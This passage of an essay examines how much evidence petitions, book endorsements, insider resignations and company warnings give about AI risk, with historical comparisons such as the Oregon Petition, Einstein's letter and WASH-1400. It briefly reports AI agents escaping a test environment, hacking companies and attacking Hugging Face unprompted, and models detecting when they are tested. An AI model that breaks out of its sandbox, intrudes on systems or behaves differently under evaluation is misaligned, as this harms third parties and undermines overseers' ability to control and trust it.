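An organiser can get more signatures by making a statement vaguer, but each signature is then weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and half of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If the statement says that the risk deserves serious attention, 60% of the worried half and 30% of the others might sign. The list would then have 450 names, and two-thirds of the signers would put the chance at 10% or more. If the statement says instead that the chance is at least 10%, perhaps only 30% of the worried half would commit to a number, along with 2% of the others, who sign carelessly. That list would have 160 names, and 94% of the signers would hold the stated view.

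All four AI statements resemble the vaguer text, since none gives a probability of disaster. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) comes closest to a forecast. Its signers see "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. That could mean 2% or 50%, so even if humans kept control of AI for the next thirty years, the signers could still say they had been right about the risk.

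In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi takes the letter's wording to be deliberate. The organisers asked only for tools, so people who think it is too early to slow down could also sign. They also wrote of "pacing" development instead of pausing or stopping it, and did not spell out the scale of the threat. The blogger thinks this was the right choice and that a more explicit text would have lost many signatures.

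Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that the text existed but objected to much of it, clause by clause. He thought the opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed" was a feeble way to describe a dispute over whether AI will probably destroy civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also noticed that "emerging risks" could refer either to AI models breaking into other companies' computers, which had just happened, or to machines replacing humanity. A politician could read the phrase in the milder sense when some signers meant the other.

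The signers' comments support his point. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, includes 70 of them. An Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while an OpenAI employee was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. A Google researcher warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a careful plan to an improvised one. Counting all three signatures as support for slowing down would be wrong for at least one of them and probably two.

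News reports and organisers' own publicity can make an already imprecise statement less precise. ABC7 Los Angeles' headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went beyond the request for tools, although Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* said that this was not a call to pause. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* repeated the comparison. The signers had agreed to put AI on a list of priorities with nuclear war, which someone could do while still thinking nuclear war ten times as likely.

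### How many opinions a list contains

Even when signers mean the same thing, 1,100 of them don't provide 1,100 separate pieces of evidence. Imagine that each has an estimate of some risk, equal to the true value plus an error. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in the average. If the signers have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues, they will often be wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't remove the part of the error that they share. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number, the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally accurate:

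effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of signers and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two signers' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 1,100 signers | Effective number, 2,200 signers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

However many people sign, they count as at most 1 ÷ ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between their judgments. With a correlation of 0.1, which most people would consider weak, a long list of signatures provides about as much evidence as ten independent judges, and doubling its length adds almost nothing.

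The formula assumes that all the errors have the same typical size, that the correlation is the same for every pair of signers, and that the reader takes a simple average of their estimates. Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers, so 10 and 92 are illustrations. The formula also overstates how much a list of signatures shows, because it assumes that the estimates come from a fair sample. Signers agree to a statement without giving a numerical estimate, and people who would have refused to sign are not on the list.

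The views of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are probably somewhat correlated. By akrolsmir's count, 1,116 of the 1,134 signers on the first day worked for four companies, and 533 of them for Anthropic. Colleagues see the same internal results. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, so an employee may have been following his lead, or at least have had little to fear from joining him. All the signers had also just heard the same alarming news. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies.

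The spread of employers matters more than the length of the list. Suppose that signers' errors correlate at 0.2 between colleagues and 0.05 between people at different companies. The 1,116 signers at the four companies would then have an average correlation of about 0.1, making them equivalent to about 10 independent signers. The same number of people spread evenly over twenty companies would be equivalent to about 17. On these assumptions, an organiser would gain more from a few dozen signatures at companies not yet on the list than from another thousand at Anthropic.

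The signers may still be right. Colleagues may agree because they have seen the same strong evidence, and AI company employees see evidence that outsiders don't. In that case, it makes more sense to treat them as one well-informed source and ask what they saw than to count each signature as separate evidence.

She should also ask how many people could have signed and didn't. thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the list with company sizes on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The staff totals are rough, and both they and the list include people with no research role, such as a recruiter and a content producer who signed. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, since many employees will not have had time to consider the list or will have avoided all public statements. The views of about 96% of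 the staff at these companies are missing, so she can't tell from the list what a typical employee thinks.

### The Oregon Petition

The standard example of a misleading list of signatures is a 1998 petition against limits on greenhouse gases. It was started by Arthur Robinson, a chemist who ran the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine. The signers declared that there was no convincing scientific evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. More than 31,000 Americans eventually signed, and opponents of climate policy still cite the petition as proof that scientists are divided.

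Robinson mailed the petition with a covering letter by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and an article on climate laid out like a paper in the Academy's journal. No journal had reviewed and published the article. The letter and the layout could suggest that the Academy backed the petition, but the Academy publicly denied any connection with it.

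Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a broadly scientific subject could sign the Oregon Petition, which disputes that greenhouse gas emissions will cause catastrophic warming. By the organisers' count, the final list of 31,487 people included 10,102 with training in engineering, 3,046 in medicine and 39 in climatology. The website Skeptical Science estimated that about 10.6 million Americans had earned a qualifying degree since 1970, so roughly 0.3% of those eligible had signed. A campaigner could probably find that share of graduates to support almost any view.

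In 2001, *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject and was able to identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three did not remember it, one had died and five did not reply. The magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, a respectable number but a small part of the field.

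A survey of everyone in a defined group gives a very different result from the petition. When Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman polled earth scientists in 2009, 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate and published actively on it said that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. The petition asked a different question, and a scientist could accept that humans are warming the planet while doubting that the result will be catastrophic. Even so, readers could not have inferred the survey result from the petition.

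The petition does affect the public. In a study of about 2,000 Americans by Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017), the 97% consensus message on climate change raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. A screenshot of the petition's website, shown alone, lowered estimates by 9 points. When people saw the message and then the petition, the two effects almost cancelled out. The petition had much less effect when the experimenters warned people in advance, for example by pointing out that some signatures were fake and very few signers had a background in climate science.

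The AI lists are less misleading than the Oregon Petition because anyone can compare them with surveys of the field. The 2023 survey suggests that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so the prominent signers of the extinction statement do not come from a tiny fringe. But most signers of the superintelligence statement are members of the public, so their names are evidence of public feeling. Treating them as a count of experts would be the same mistake as trusting the Oregon Petition.

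### Praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Book endorsements create a different problem, because someone can praise a book without accepting its thesis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. This claim is much bolder than any in the four statements. It is also clear enough that it could be false, so a list of people who had signed it would be informative.

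Most of the well-known people who praised the book did not vouch for its main claim. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank and a Nobel laureate in economics, recommended it as a clear and compelling account of the dangers that advanced AI could pose. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought that sceptics and believers alike needed to understand its arguments. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, said he doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction. He allowed that this might be a failure of imagination on his part, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

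Shanahan's candour shows that someone who doubts the book's thesis may still endorse it. If believers and doubters are about equally willing to praise a book, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and their praise should hardly change a reader's estimate of the danger. The praise is better evidence that the book is readable and that serious people find the subject worth their time. As with the civil servant's report, readers learn nothing from the cover about people who declined to endorse the book.

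Several reviewers who knew the subject well thought the danger was real but the book made a weak case that disaster was nearly certain. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, called its first two parts the best available introduction to the problem for a general audience. He wrote that he would happily recommend the book, even though it had not persuaded him of its thesis and left out counterarguments he considered crucial. The philosopher William MacAskill was more critical, objecting that it relied on an analogy with human evolution, assumed a sudden jump in AI ability, and treated any flaw in an AI's goals as if it would be catastrophic. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, also complained that the book did too little to defend the idea of a sudden jump.

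A version of Shlegeris's review short enough for the back cover would look like support for the title. The full review is more useful than a bare endorsement from someone more famous because it gives reasons that a reader can compare with the book. His doubts don't show that the thesis is false, and the authors have replied to many such objections elsewhere. But a civil servant with one afternoon would learn more about the argument from his review and MacAskill's than from all the praise on the cover.

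### Attention and probability estimates

Famous names help get a warning noticed, as Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs suggests. The pause letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures within two months, and Struckman and Kupiec think the experts' names among them made it famous. FLI reported that UNESCO had used the letter to urge governments to adopt its principles on AI ethics. However, FLI was describing the success of its own campaign, and some of this attention would have come anyway because GPT-4 had been released just before the letter.

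*Pacing the Frontier* also influenced the language state lawmakers used. Five weeks after it appeared, a letter from lawmakers on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) used its central phrase, urging AI companies to find ways to "pace the frontier" together. The lawmakers gave the alarming behaviour of recent AI models as a reason, so they may have borrowed only the wording. Endorsements can also make it safer for officials to act on views they already hold. A reader of thezvi's post who sometimes talks to policy makers commented that public signals like this give them cover for a wider range of actions. Another commenter expected the statement to have no effect on US policy.

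A list of names can reasonably change some probability estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, raised his estimate that the world will handle AI sensibly, largely because so many company employees had signed in support of preparations. His revision concerned how companies and governments would respond, and the signatures are direct evidence about that, but much less direct evidence about whether AI systems will escape control.

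None of the studies described so far measured how endorsements change experts' estimates of the danger. The peer-review experiments varied the author's name and measured reviewers' judgments of quality. Struckman and Kupiec spoke only to people who had signed. A survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared views before and after, but could not separate the influence of famous supporters from that of the discussion.

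The closest thing to a test of whether these endorsements changed expert opinion comes from two surveys that weren't designed for that purpose. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in autumn 2023. In between, hundreds of their most eminent colleagues signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both years. However, different people answered each time, and much else happened in AI between the surveys. Respondents also tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median could have stayed the same even if the statements had slightly changed many researchers' views.

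## Warnings from people who build the technology

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it, or who did until recently. They know things outsiders don't, but their salaries, shares and reputations depend on what people believe about AI. A speaker's interests matter because they affect how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false. A car dealer's praise for a car is weak evidence that it's good, since he would praise it anyway, but a buyer has more reason to believe him if he says the brakes are bad, because saying so could lose him the sale.

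The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested in 1966 whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Participants read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for tougher or more lenient courts. The criminal failed to persuade readers when he argued for leniency, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher courts.

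The result could matter for AI researchers, whom the public trusts less than other scientists. But the experiment measured only agreement, and a criminal's interests in court are much clearer than what an AI company gains or loses when its staff say its products could kill people.

### Cheap and costly warnings

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI researcher has strong evidence of a coming disaster, which is odds of 1 to 9. The researcher then publishes a warning without giving anything up. If researchers with strong evidence do this 60% of the time and those with weak evidence do it 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

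Suppose a researcher resigns and gives up valuable shares to warn about a technology he helped build. Perhaps 20% of researchers with strong evidence would do that, but only 2% of those with weak evidence. If a reader initially put the chance that his evidence was strong at 10%, the warning raises the odds tenfold, from 1:9 to 10:9, and the estimate to 53%.

Resigning to give a warning directly shows conviction, but it is only indirect evidence that the conviction is well founded, because someone who is certain for bad reasons may resign just as readily. If 10% of researchers with weak evidence would resign, instead of 2%, the ratio falls to 2, and a warning accompanied by a resignation is no stronger as evidence than one made without any sacrifice.

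At the other extreme, a company might issue a warning purely as marketing and be equally likely to do so whether or not it had evidence of danger. The ratio is then 1, and the reader's estimate stays at 10%. Showing that a warning is marketing removes a reason to believe in the danger but is not evidence against it.

### How many people could have resigned

The 53% applies to a researcher whom the reader picked before knowing what he would do. News reports pick people after they have resigned. Imagine that AI companies have 5,000 employees, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning even though the evidence is weak. The chance of at least one such resignation is:

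1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

At least one resignation is almost certain with or without strong evidence, so news of a resignation should leave the reader's estimate at about 10%. The number of resignations is more informative. If strong evidence made each employee ten times as likely to leave, she should expect about fifty departures with such evidence and five without it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists several departures over safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Nobody knows how many people would resign over safety if the evidence of risk were weak, and colleagues influence one another's decisions to leave, so a short list of resignations can't settle how strong the evidence is.

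Some people who worry about the technology also keep quiet. Geoffrey Hinton had avoided criticising any company while Google employed him, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic once put concealed clauses in severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. If so, a reader can't assume that people who left quietly had no concerns.

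Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was 75, so he probably risked less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. But his reputation rests on the methods he was warning about, which gave him a reason to want them to be safe.

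Selection is also less of a problem in Hinton's case, because any list of the field's most eminent researchers made in advance would have included him. It would also have included Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but dismisses warnings of extinction. A reader who counts Hinton's warning should therefore count LeCun's dissent too.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

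On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

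Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He gave them up shortly before the company's stock market listing on 19 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still held shares in OpenAI. His warning could lower the value of those shares if alarm about AI hurts the companies that build it, or raise it if alarm advertises how powerful their products are.

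His sacrifice lends more support to some of his claims than to others. He heard directly what his colleagues feared when they spoke in private. He also said that models can now detect when researchers are testing them, which other researchers can check. But the claim that AI could kill everyone is a forecast, and access to a company's models helps less with forecasting. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, he also wrote that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

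Colleagues soon confirmed that he had described their views accurately. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Zeteo collected similar posts from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One was from Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind, who wondered whether his post would get him into more trouble.

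Posting is a smaller sacrifice than resigning. The people who posted had also read Coxon's thread, and often one another's replies, so their posts do not count as independent judgments. Still, a reader looking in advance for people who should know about the danger might well have chosen the heads of Anthropic's safety teams, and their posts are good evidence that the fear inside the company is real.

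Marks's remark about seniority is harder to interpret, because senior staff may be more worried after seeing more alarming evidence, or the most worried people may have joined first and risen furthest. A company that attracts worried people will have worried staff regardless of how its models behave. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, point out that Anthropic began when employees left OpenAI over safety. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

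Other current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind were sceptical of warnings of mass death, according to a BBC report relayed by the Albanian news site Mesazhi. Some reacted to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Fraser disputed only that disaster is certain, and Hubinger's estimate allows for nearly a 90% chance that it won't happen within the decade.

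Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety company, told the BBC that the mockery was partly because the idea that AI might kill everyone was not new to people working on AI. He thought experts' views were more nuanced than they appeared in the public debate, and pointed to concrete dangers such as hackers getting round a model's safeguards.

The sceptics have interests too. Someone who works for Meta may prefer to think its products are harmless, while the founder of a safety company gains if people worry about AI. The BBC's interviews can't show how common scepticism is, just as the replies to Coxon can't show how common fear is.

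Coxon's thread received far more attention than earlier warnings with much the same content. It passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of this, because by September most Americans had turned against building new data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show how serious the danger is. The attention did bring a political response, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", though the Pentagon rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

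### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

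Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, governments would then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement he had signed in July.

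The essay is closer to the cheap warning than to the costly one. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be good policy, since companies will more easily accept a plan that costs them less, but it makes the proposal weaker evidence of what he knows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that he is sincere. If he is, the figures for the cheap warning apply. If he isn't, he would issue the warning 60% of the time whatever his evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.3, and her estimate rises from 10% to 13%.

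His rivals' replies add little more. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and also promised to admit outside evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. The same magazine's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

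Agreement between competitors can serve their own interests. Companies that all fear being overtaken would benefit from slowing down together, so they could welcome the plan even if they thought the danger was small. Reassurance from the industry calls for the same caution. Business Today reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, said a slowdown would not happen.

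### Four readings of the warnings

Axios's reporters think the alarm is sincere. Over several months, they talked to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened, but the reporters also called the warnings vague and impossible to validate.

Others see these warnings as marketing. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This is a fair point about their interests and about who chooses to work there, but outsiders can't observe unreleased models or private conversations, so ignoring insiders would mean losing evidence that nobody else has.

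Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told Gulf News that the warnings were science fiction and that AI companies found them tempting because they attracted certain kinds of staff. Amodei partly confirms this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. A reputation for caution can therefore be commercially valuable even when the caution is genuine.

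Critics also suspect that these warnings are a bid for favourable regulation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". But TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a Reuters report that federal requirements could reduce AI companies' profits by delaying new models.

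*The MisAnthropic Statement* combines several of these charges. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The National counted at least 80 signers, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

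The signers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon campaigns for faster AI development. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, signed two months after Zeteo listed him among those who backed Coxon's warning. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

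### Evidence that would separate the readings

The four readings can all be partly true, since a company can believe its warnings and profit from them. But they lead to different expectations about what the company will do when warning people costs it money.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Private messages match public warnings, and the company accepts costs that its rivals do not share |
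| Marketing | Warnings increase before share sales and stop when they put off customers or investors |
| Recruitment | Staff are less worried before they join than after, or less worried in private than in public |
| Favourable regulation | The company supports rules that burden smaller rivals and opposes rules that would restrict its own work |

Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, which counts against the idea that he invented his concern to sell shares. He also says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

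The statement's supporters point to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate. Keeping that pledge would have required a sacrifice, so abandoning it weakens the case that the company's warnings are sincere, but doesn't refute it. A company that truly feared AI might also refuse to stop while less careful rivals carried on. Coxon said this was the reasoning inside Anthropic, where people understood the risks but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, argued that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to intervene. Slowing down would be much more convincing than an essay because of the sacrifice involved, which is also why few companies would do it.

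OpenAI may have accepted a larger cost. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* that Altman said a stock market listing in 2026 would be ill-advised, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. Globes could not tell whether Coxon's warning had changed the plan or OpenAI had already decided to wait. Internal records from before September would help show which.

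Documents written for investors are useful evidence because a company can face legal penalties for misleading them. Anthropic's filing before its listing described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its AI model, Claude, helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Max Tegmark, who signed the statement against the company, told The National that the filing contradicted its leaders' public warnings about the same process. But a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. It would be more revealing if the company had told investors that the danger was remote while telling the public that it was urgent.

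The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Lobbying records could test this charge, because the exact amendments Anthropic sought would show whether it was trying to escape restrictions or fix faults in the drafting.

None of this evidence would show whether the warnings are correct, because sincere people can be wrong. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could help show that if they can publish their findings on how its models behave. Their reports would give outsiders something to check besides the motives of the people issuing the warnings.

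## Five disputed technical forecasts and what became of them

Nobody can yet check the warnings about AI against events, but some older technical forecasts have had decades to succeed or fail. Each of the five below rested on physics or modelling that most readers could not check, and each had a well-known person, an institution or a specialist behind it. Four were warnings, and the other, a US government study of nuclear reactors, was a reassurance, included because trust in a source can make people too calm as well as too frightened.

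### Einstein's letter on uranium, 1939

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split led to two more, the 80th round alone would split about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found signs that such a chain reaction was possible, but nobody had produced one.

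Szilard and his colleagues first approached Albert Einstein because he knew the queen of Belgium and they wanted to keep Germany away from the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). They then decided to write to President Roosevelt. Szilard worried that a warning from someone as little known as himself would be ignored, as *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* recounts, so he drafted the letter and Einstein signed it.

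In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) openly based his expectations on work by Fermi and Szilard that he had seen in manuscript. His signature therefore added evidence about the physics only to the extent that he would have refused to sign if he had thought the manuscripts were wrong.

Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in mid-October 1939, after war had broken out in Europe. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, presented the case in person, and Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium. An earlier approach by Fermi achieved much less, even though he had just won the Nobel prize in physics. He met Navy officials in March 1939, and they only expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Sachs's access to the president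 may have mattered as much as Einstein's fame.

The hearing, before a committee made up of the director of the Bureau of Standards and two military officers, led to a first government grant of only $6,000. Szilard's memorandum to the committee, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), described a trial that might need 100 metric tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. He admitted that nobody could yet predict with any assurance whether it would work. Officials who read that had some reason to start small, though $6,000 was far too little for the trial he described.

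On 9 October 1941, almost two years after he heard about Einstein's letter, Roosevelt approved a plan to build a bomb, according to the chronology in The Spokesman-Review. By then MAUD, a committee of British scientists, had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The Nuclear Museum has no doubt that the letter was vital. OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, treats Roosevelt's decision of October 1939 as only the first of many. The long delay fits that more modest view. Einstein took no part in the project, because the authorities refused him a security clearance in 1940.

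The bombs of 1945 proved Szilard right about the physics, but he was wrong to think that Germany might build a bomb first, since its programme never came close. Einstein's signature endorsed both claims, although his standing as a physicist was good evidence about the first and hardly any about the second.

### *The Limits to Growth*, 1972

*The Limits to Growth* came from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. The Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists, commissioned and promoted the study. According to the group's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the book's main conclusion was that if humanity kept pursuing economic growth regardless of environmental costs, food supplies, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply during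 the twenty-first century.

The team reached this conclusion with World3, a computer model based on the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who founded the method called system dynamics. World3 tracks population, industry, food, services, resources and pollution, and recalculates each from the others step by step. In its standard run, industry uses up the resources that are easiest to extract. Extracting the rest takes more machinery, which leaves less to invest elsewhere, so industrial output falls, followed by food and population. Because each effect takes time to appear, the modelled society grows past what it can sustain before shrinking, a pattern the team called overshoot.

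When use grows steadily, the forecast from such a model depends surprisingly little on how much of a resource exists. Suppose a mineral would last 100 years at the present rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, it lasts about 47 years. Five times as much would last 500 years at the present rate, but only about 94 with that growth.

Economists replied that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes before it runs out. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known criticism in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973). He objected that Forrester had not tested the relationships in his model against evidence, and he showed that modest changes to its assumptions about technology, substitution and population could turn collapse into continued growth. Forrester's model was the forerunner of World3,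 so not all of Nordhaus's detailed criticisms apply to World3, but World3 had no prices either. The MIT team partly answered the economists by doubling the stock of resources in World3, which still produced a collapse, this time because of pollution.

Graham Turner compared the model's scenarios with later data in 2008 and 2012, and found that the data lay closest to a scenario that ended in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that two scenarios fitted best. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but one ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while in the other new technology softens the decline. Herrington also notes that the differences between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. If the data so far are about equally probable under both scenarios (a likelihood ratio close to 1), the good fit doesn't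 show whether to expect a collapse.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) went further and adjusted the model's settings to match the data better. The recalibrated model still showed overshoot and collapse, but most quantities peaked higher and a few years later. A collapse in the coming years is therefore compatible with the record, but a different kind of model that includes prices might fit at least as well. Titotal made the same point about the curves behind *AI 2027*.

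*Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) also points out that researchers cannot easily check World3's measures of non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, which drive the collapse, against available data. Herrington's interests matter too, since she has served on a Club of Rome commission, although anyone can repeat her comparison. The dispute remains open more than fifty years after publication because the book's central forecast concerns a turning point that the model places around now or a little later.

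### A reassurance about nuclear reactors, 1975

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was, partly to advise Congress on the law that limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had an obvious interest in the answer. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a member of the commission's staff, wondered whether they should dare to attempt such a study before they really knew how.

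The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the study, known as WASH-1400, which was published in October 1975. No large commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the team had to calculate the chance of one from the failure rates of parts. They used event trees to trace the possible consequences of a mishap and fault trees to trace the possible causes of a failure.

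The calculated risk depends heavily on whether parts fail independently. A safety system might fail only if two valves fail together, with each valve failing once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million uses. But if a tenth of each valve's failures are what engineers call common cause failures, in which something such as a maintenance mistake disables both valves, then both fail about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often.

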